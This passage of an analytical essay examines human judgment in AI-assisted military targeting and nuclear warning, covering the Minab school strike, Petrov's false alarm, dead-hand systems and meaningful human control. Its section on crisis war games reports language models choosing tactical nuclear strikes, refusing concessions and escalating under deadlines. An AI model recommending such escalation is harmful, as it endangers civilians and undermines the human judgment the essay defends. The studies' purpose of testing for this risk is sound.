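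If CNN's sources are right, even the database included a warning that the record was out of date. Such a warning can't show that a building is a school, but it gives a reviewer a reason to stop and check other sources. For this building, the analyst's note was in another American system, and the website and business listing were publicly available online.

A search of this kind could have fitted into the schedule. If it took 15 minutes for each target, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours, or about 12 hours of work for each of 21 people. A full refresh takes far longer. The United States needed more than a year to update several thousand old targets in North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence, an effort it began in 2017. A pause just before a war is too short for that work, so an army that wants to attack quickly has to keep its records current in peacetime. With only a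 few days left, it can still check the oldest records first, particularly those for buildings near homes.

In this case, such a check need not have delayed the assault. Planners wanted to hit Iran's forces before they could respond, but staff could have taken this one building off the first day's list and struck the rest of the base. Leaving it for a few days would have made very little difference to the attackers unless it had contained something that Iran needed in the opening hours.

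Delay alone might also have saved lives, even if nobody had discovered the mistake. Parents were already collecting their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A missile that arrived a few hours later, or at night, would probably have hit a much emptier building. The few hours' delay would have helped only by luck, but striking at night is an ordinary precaution. Planners can consider who might be near a building at ten in the morning even if they wrongly believe it is military, and looking for lower-risk options was part of the civilian-harm specialists' work.

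Bloomberg's sources say it is unclear whether a review by those specialists would have raised questions about the site. The specialists might have relied on the same database, and the no-strike list was out of date. But while the planners were asking how the target fitted the operation's aims, the specialists would have mapped the surroundings to find out where the civilians were, which makes a school with a football pitch easier to find.

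### Review tools built after the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising a later Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Staff now receive more open-source information and must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. The software also helps analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use.

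These tools address the right problem because they can bring in evidence from outside the database. A program that compared every target with public maps would probably have flagged a school that had a website and business listing. It could check 1,000 targets overnight, which makes this one of the better uses of automation in targeting. The check would help much less with a family sheltering in an abandoned warehouse, since they would have no website or map entry.

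Nobody has published how many wrong targets the new functions catch or miss. "Some anomalies" could mean anything from schools wrongly listed as targets to spelling mistakes. The Pentagon could measure the software's accuracy by planting known errors among real entries and counting how many it flags. Without such a test, part of the original problem may recur. Before Minab, some staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for stale data. Now that it does, at least to some extent, they have more reason to stop checking for themselves.

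Maven also still can't correct MIDB, the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one day's list, the old classification stays in MIDB until someone changes it there. Another planner could find the same building next month. Roughly the same thing happened to the remark from 2019.

The effect of a flag also depends on how people respond to it. If commanders did override warnings about old data in February, they could have overridden a better warning too. Central Command could instead require staff to take any flagged target off the list until a named person has checked it against a second source. If the software flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and each check took 30 minutes, the checks would take 100 hours of work, or about nine people working one 12-hour day. The other 800 strikes could go ahead in the meantime.

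## Hesitation in nuclear warning and international crises

An army can usually spend half an hour checking whether a building is a military target and still bomb it afterwards, but a government warned of a nuclear attack may have only half an hour in total, roughly the time a missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia. In that time, its officers must check the warning and tell their leaders, who must then decide what to do.

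### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, the Soviet satellite network Oko, which watched American missile fields, reported a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow where computers analysed the satellites' data. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to react. The computers soon reported four more missiles.

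When the alarm came, the Soviet Union expected an American attack and had prepared for all-out retaliation, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

Sweeney (2022) notes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. He told them the alert was a false alarm, despite the protocol and the pressure to act quickly that NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles rather than five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

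The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because ground radars can't see over the horizon and would have shown nothing for several minutes even in a real attack. Petrov judged the alarm false before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and they continued to detect nothing, which supported his judgment. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the satellite warning system had mistaken for missile launches.

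Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. They could have waited for radar confirmation or ordered retaliation. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would even have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of one system. It had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but the claim is plausible. Petrov certainly spared his leaders a dangerous decision, but nobody knows what they would have decided.

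### What one correct judgment proves

Invented numbers can show why Petrov's reasoning was good. Suppose that on any given night the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000 and the chance of an attack is one in 100,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If false alarms usually show a handful of missiles, but only one attack in 100 would begin with so few, an alarm showing five missiles has about a one in 10,000 chance of being real.

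The firing threshold is also much higher here than for the suspicious vehicle in the earlier model. Launching missiles at the United States would not have stopped American missiles already in flight, and a mistaken launch would have started a nuclear war.

The Petrov episode shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and that someone with permission to doubt it can stop the error from spreading. One case can't show how often people would do this. People remember Petrov because he was right, and another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on. His main assumption, that a real attack would involve many missiles, could also have been wrong, since an attacker might begin with a few aimed at the enemy's leaders.

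A program that declared an attack only when satellites and radars agreed would also have rejected this alarm, so the case does not prove that people judge alarms better than software. But Petrov could doubt the system without knowing what had gone wrong, while the program's designers would have needed to expect satellite errors, and Oko's designers had evidently failed to prevent this one.

### Perimeter and the proposal for an American "dead hand"

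Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with Perimeter, a system designed to ensure retaliation even if its leaders died. It entered service in 1985, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how the Soviet nuclear launch system Perimeter worked. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered but rejected a fully automated version.

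Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. He reasoned that leaders who were sure someone would retaliate quickly after their deaths could wait for better evidence before ordering a launch.

The argument depends on the officers in the bunker, who would have had almost nothing to check beyond sensor readings indicating explosions and the fact that nobody was answering. It is unclear how free they were to refuse. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not explained how it works now or how much of it is automatic.

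In August 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system in a War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. The AI system they proposed would detect an attack and direct the American response according to decisions made in advance.

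The proposed American system would remove a more important pause than Perimeter did. In Hoffman's account, Perimeter came into play only after nuclear weapons had exploded. The American system would act on signs of an incoming attack, which is what Petrov had on his screen. Its designers would also have no data from real nuclear attacks to train or test it on.

Luke O'Brien quickly responded in the same publication that the idea should remain a dead issue. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, strongly supported military AI, but he said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The United States has missile submarines hidden at sea, so it can retaliate after a surprise attack without deciding in minutes. The strongest reply is that submarines don't help if nobody is alive to give them orders, but a government can deal with that by arranging who takes over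 when a president dies, without letting software judge whether an attack has begun.

A government might still want automation because it frightens opponents. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. Having less human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

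### Language models in crisis games

Nobody is known to have given a language model the power to launch nuclear weapons. The more immediate possibility is that staff will ask one for advice during a crisis, and researchers have used games to study what models might recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 actions for each country, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran ten games for each combination. In each game, the same model played all eight countries. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

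In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual safety training, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time. All of these models are now obsolete. No people played the game, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful.

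*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played the two-move crisis in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same crisis, with 80 games for each configuration. Nuclear weapons were not among the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

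In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But among teams that chose de-escalation in that move, 65 per cent of expert teams chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of simulated teams. There were so few expert teams that the smaller of these gaps could be due to chance.

The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did. A commander using such a model to rehearse an argument would mostly hear agreement.

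### Payne's nuclear games

Payne's study used newer models and longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

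In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than an enemy's cities. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model played 14 sides, 12 against its rivals and two against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or beyond | 100% | 100% | 93% |
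| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| All-out nuclear war by the model's own choice | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows differ because the game included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' behaviour. The objection is fair for all-out war, but both of GPT-5.2's accidents began with severe choices, a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

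GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a known final turn, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, an AI adviser that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may be much less restrained in a crisis with an ultimatum.

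In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

The rules encouraged this, since the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Payne also had no human players to compare with the models, and 21 games is a small sample. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call the headlines from such experiments alarming.

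### From a game to real advice

Two later studies suggest that the design of a test can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make a single decision for a nuclear-armed country facing a country without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. Each model answered 30 times in each of 12 combinations of scenario and language.

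*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, with no game to win. It varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of escalation answers but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

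GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of these 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in each of Touchent's conditions, reached tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because a long game offers many chances to escalate. A 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, gives about a 28 per cent chance of nuclear use at least once. Much of the rest probably comes from what each test rewarded.

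These results therefore can't predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government, but they do show that some models will recommend one if the instructions make winning the goal and don't mention casualties. A planner under pressure could easily write such instructions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) sensibly argues that these experiments can add to historical research and studies of people but can't replace them.

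The models' inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real advice, because it doesn't depend on which answer is right. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked once would see one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that the next answer might be different.

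Small changes in the question also affected the models' choices. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The effect of changing the reasoning language is harder to defend. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in a scenario where it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched 37 per cent of the time.

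A headquarters could ask a model the same question several times in different words and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This would catch inconsistent advice but miss advice that is consistently bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

### When two automated systems react to each other

A crisis could also escalate without anyone asking for advice. Suppose a patrol drone drifts towards an enemy warship, and the ship automatically jams it. The drone's software classifies jamming as an attack and alerts a missile battery on the coast, which switches on its targeting radar. The ship is programmed to fire at any radar targeting it. Each rule makes sense on its own, and each side adopted its rules because it could lose its ship or battery by waiting. Together the rules could start a battle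 in ten seconds, before either government knew that the drone was off course.

Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators' report, one investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

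An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and buyers came back. The pause was too short for a person to investigate anything, but it helped because it interrupted the programs' reactions to each other. Armed forces could build similar limits into their systems, such as a rule that a ship may shoot down a missile automatically but needs an order to attack the launcher.

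The comparison fails in several ways. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no one has that power over two hostile armies. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Low prices attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas a damaged ship may create pressure for revenge.

Other differences make war less prone to such a spiral. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to move, while trades take a fraction of a second, and most weapons still need a human order. A flash war is most plausible where machines already act quickly on their own, as in jamming, cyber operations and missile defence. It probably would not lead to nuclear use by itself, but it could leave leaders trying to explain a real battle with incomplete information and little time.

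### Promises to keep people in charge

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said this in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.

The Biden–Xi statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it created no inspections. Verification would be difficult in any case, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software in command bunkers. In the United States, a bill that Ted Lieu and Edward Markey introduced in 2023 would have legally required human oversight of nuclear launches, but Congress did not pass it that year.

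In September 2026 the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to a UN News report reposted by kolaking. Such warnings could help leaders recognise an accident before they retaliate, but the mechanism would not limit what software may do in a nuclear command system. In the same report, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the role of human judgment is shrinking in military decisions, including nuclear ones.

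The promises also differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision was never Petrov's to make, so a country could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep that promise. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. That would cover someone like Petrov, but a later president can change the policy.

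## What meaningful human control requires

A government can promise to keep people in charge of its weapons without specifying how much those people must know or what they must be able to stop. In March 2013, a British defence minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 wanted to know what that meant. Its critique of British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase soon became central to the international debate.

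A British doctrine note from 2011 described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on its own, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. A person would still have chosen the area and the type of target. Article 36 replied that those choices couldn't be enough for human control, since nobody was proposing a weapon that operated without any human instructions.

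The group set three requirements. People responsible for an attack need information about the area, the weapon's likely effects and why an object "has been suggested as a target". An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack can include several objects, but the group believes control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each need fresh thought.

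The phrase "meaningful human control" spread because governments could agree on it without agreeing on what it meant. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people began to drop the words "over individual attacks". The phrase could then mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions (choosing and attacking targets), or each attack. A navy that lets a gun fire automatically at missiles could accept the first meaning, because an officer decides when to switch the gun on, and a campaigner who wanted a person to approve every shot could still support the same phrase.

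Britain used the term broadly. In June 2013, a minister repeated the promise but acknowledged that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode within limits set by a person (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Britain later accepted that defining "human control" would be an essential first step for the talks planned for 2017 (Article 36, *UK government*).

### Practical conditions

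Meaningful human control can be defined by what it requires in practice, usually a predictable system, an informed user, limits on place, time and type of target, and the ability to intervene. ICRC (2019), a Red Cross working paper, notes that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for supervision, reliability and operating limits.

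According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), operators control a system only if they know that it is reliable and suits the context. Suppose an army wants to send a drone into a valley to search for tanks. The drone is predictable if tests show that it attacks tanks and leaves tractors alone. Its operator also has to know whether those tests apply in the valley, because a drone that passed in a desert may fail in a forest.

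Limits on place and time reduce the number of surprises. A drone that searches two square kilometres for 20 minutes will encounter fewer tractors than one that searches 200 square kilometres for a day. If traffic is spread evenly, the second drone has about 7,200 times as many chances to encounter something nobody foresaw. An operator with a working radio link can intervene if a tractor appears. If jamming may cut the link, the army can partly compensate by reducing the search area and time.

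The list of conditions is useful to engineers and commanders, but it doesn't settle how much of each is enough or explain why a person who sets the limits and then leaves might still be in control.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical answer. It applies John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions to people and machines acting together. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail to respond to reasons, while someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons that belong to somebody else.

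Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Testing this means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. They give the example of a program that seems to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but is really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting program could likewise score well by recognising the mud on military lorries, and then mistake a muddy farm vehicle for a military one.

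The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present at the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. A commander who activates a weapon and then leaves can be responsible in the same way.

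Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Engineers also need something more specific to build from, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) found that nobody had yet turned the two conditions into general system properties.

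### An approval in twenty seconds

An invented case makes the conditions easier to judge. A program rates a man's likelihood of being a fighter at 88 out of 100, mainly because his phone was often in contact with a known militant's, but he bought the phone second-hand last week. An officer sees his name, the score and the location of his house. The officer has 20 seconds to decide, about as long as one Israeli officer described spending on each name from Lavender, and approves the strike.

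The army's reason for attacking the man is that he is a fighter, so tracking requires that the outcome would be different if he weren't one. The outcome would not change, because the score, the screen and the approval would all be the same. The officer and the program together fail the condition, and giving the officer 40 seconds with the same screen would not help. It might help if the screen also showed that the phone's pattern of calls changed completely last week, even if the officer had only 20 seconds.

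Suppose the program's developers know that its scores go wrong when a phone changes hands, but assume that officers check for this. The officer approving a strike knows they will be blamed if it is wrongful, but believes the program has already checked. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. This is what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by a responsibility gap.

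Suppose also that a colonel set the 20-second limit after reading a report on the problem with second-hand phones. The colonel understood the system and knew who would answer for its results, so the strike is traceable to the colonel. If the colonel deliberately accepted deaths from this problem, the system may satisfy tracking, because it acts in line with the colonel's reasons. It fails tracking if the relevant reasons are those of the people who wrote the law of war.

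The answer then depends on whose reasons count, which the theory leaves open. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly argues that tracking is not value-neutral. Leaving this open is a serious weakness for a government drafting a rule. The theory is better at identifying who is to blame, in this case the colonel more than the officer.

### The Red Cross's proposed rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids some of these difficulties by proposing rules for weapons instead of a definition of control. It first recommended them to states in May 2021, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest legal argument for them. Some of the examples in the table are the ICRC's own.

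| Proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | A drone that goes on learning in flight and changes what it attacks |
| Ban weapons designed or used to attack people directly | A gun that fires by itself at anyone crossing a field |
| Allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature | A tank or a warship, but not a hotel where troops are staying |
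| Limit how long they operate, over what area and how many strikes they make | A search of one bay for an hour, with two missiles |
| Allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | The open sea, but not a city |
| Require supervision and a way to intervene and switch them off, or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | A ship's gun whose crew can stop it |

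The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, and wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. The user can do this only if the possibilities are few. It is easier for tanks, which remain military objectives, than for a civilian lorry, which becomes one only while it carries soldiers to the front.

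People are harder still, because their legal status can change in seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Countries even disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

Many current weapons would meet these rules. A Phalanx gun on a ship at sea attacks incoming missiles, and its crew can stop it. If Ukrainian officials are right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would break several of the rules, since it apparently looked for propane tanks in a city and had no link to an operator.

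The rules would also have drawbacks. Suppose a drone could recognise a tank that was shelling a town from a village street, and jamming made remote control impossible. The ban on use near civilians would forbid the attack, and the army might fall back on artillery that endangered more civilians. The ICRC could reply that the law already restricts the artillery, and that an exception for accurate drones would depend on armies' claims about accuracy.

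The ICRC wants a treaty soon because the most successful bans came before armies used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. The ban on anti-personnel mines has greatly reduced the number of victims, but some military powers won't give up mines before their rivals do. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November talks in Geneva failed to produce a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### The legal duties when there is doubt

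Existing law already covers doubt about targets, mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The presumptions apply only if someone has a doubt. At Minab, the reviewers were reportedly confident that the school was a military building. Software that presents an old record as a label with no caveats can therefore weaken the protection without anyone breaking the rule on doubt. That makes Article 57 important, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC says the information must be up to date, and that attackers must keep collecting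 it until the attack is launched and, where feasible, during it.

Article 57 also applies after a commander has approved an attack. If the target turns out not to be military, or the harm to civilians would be excessive, those responsible must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, also includes specially protected targets, such as hospitals. A crew that sees a bus pull up beside the target therefore can't rely on the earlier approval alone.

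Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could carry out these duties. Some read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis, which software might one day do as well as a person. The ICRC answers that the article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. It accepts that machines can do some of the technical work, but argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker's failure to take precautions. The law may require the attacker to choose a different weapon if using it is feasible and would allow someone to intervene and spare civilians.

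Most states have joined the treaty. ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) counted 169 by April 2010, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined, so the treaty did not bind the attackers in Gaza or at Minab. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to these states. The ICRC identifies customary rules that correspond to the duties to verify and to cancel. Whether the presumption of civilian status is also customary is more disputed.

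### Who is responsible for a machine's mistake?

In a 2007 article, Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a machine that learns from experience, chooses its own target and kills people it should have spared.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use machines that select their own targets if it would be unfair to blame the programmers, the commander, or the machine for the choice. The programmers may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and they couldn't foresee everything it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer.

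The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. In the ICRC's view, a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and stays accountable for judging whether it is lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's more detailed version of this reply. Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures are enough, because a commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who ignores them is clearly at fault.

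Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can be in control from far away and long before the strike, but they doubt that a procedure can make the commander understand the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. These include whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. A general who can't assess these things is only formally responsible, and a criminal court might not convict them because it would usually require knowledge or intent.

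The commander's responsibility is clearest when the danger was known. A commander who sends a drone into a city knowing that it mistakes buses for troop carriers is reckless, whatever the drone does next. A fault that no one could have foreseen may leave nobody to blame, but that can happen with an ordinary shell too. Sparrow's argument is strongest when an army knows that a machine is unpredictable but can't tell how it will go wrong. Even then, someone chose to use it, and a ban like the one the ICRC proposes would make that choice unlawful.

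*Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests another remedy, in which commanders prepare "advance control directives" before an autonomous system is deployed. These directives could help establish what a commander knew and intended, but they could not make an unpredictable weapon predictable.

### The case against the concept

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a legal rule. American officials also object to the word "control" because they think it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the argument that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by "reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. This is a good reason to care about judgment, but it hardly counts against the campaigners, since Article 36 (2015) itself insisted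 that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

Critics are right that "meaningful" is vague. The law of war already depends on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", but lawyers and armed forces have learned to apply those through decades of cases. "Meaningful" has no such history, so a treaty that used it would also need to list the conditions that human control must meet.

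Another objection is that existing law is sufficient. A British minister took this position in 2013 when he told parliament the government had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 pointed out that no existing rule explicitly requires meaningful human control over each attack, and that British military doctrine accepted that attacks without it could be legal. The ICRC adds that states disagree about what existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and that specific limits would settle some of those disagreements. A critic can accept all this and still think a new requirement would be a mistake.

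That critic's best argument is that control matters only as a means to lawful results. If a weapon made fewer wrongful strikes alone than with an operator who could overrule it, anyone who wanted control only to protect civilians should prefer to let it act alone. Those who still wanted the operator would have to explain, as defenders of dignity do, why human deliberation is worth extra deaths.

The critic is right in principle, at least for people who care only about results. But nobody has published error rates from real combat that would allow this comparison, and an army's tests may not resemble the conditions in which it fights. Until there is better evidence, a person who can stop an attack is a reasonable precaution against errors that the tests missed. This argument justifies human control only where the person has the means to spot those errors, and it would be weaker if the machine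 kept doing better in independent tests.

### Does it cover decision support?

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in a debate about weapons, and most proposed rules still apply only to them. The ICRC's legal paper does not cover decision-support systems. But in a speech to the UN Security Council in November 2026, the organisation's president said more broadly that people must stay in control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons, technologies or methods armies use (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

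The main accounts of meaningful human control also apply to advisory software. Article 36 wanted operators to know why an object had been suggested as a target, and decision-support systems produce such suggestions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include decision-support interfaces in the system that must track human reasons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". Read literally, this definition could include a weapon whose operator approves every prompt without looking.

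Rules that cover only weapons have an obvious loophole. An army barred from using autonomous weapons against people could run the same software, add an approval button and give an officer a few seconds to press it. The strike on the man with the second-hand phone would not break the ICRC's proposed bans, because a person approved it. The army would still have to do everything feasible to verify the target, but outsiders would struggle to prove that it had failed to do so.

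The rules could cover only programs that name or rank particular people or objects for attack. Extending them to all military software would go too far, since a weather forecast can also influence a strike. The rules could require the screen to show the source and date of the evidence, and the reviewer to have the time and authority to reject a proposal. Inspectors can't tell from a program's code whether an officer examined the evidence, so armed forces would also have to record how long each review took and how many proposals reviewers rejected.

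## What governments, armed forces and AI companies allow

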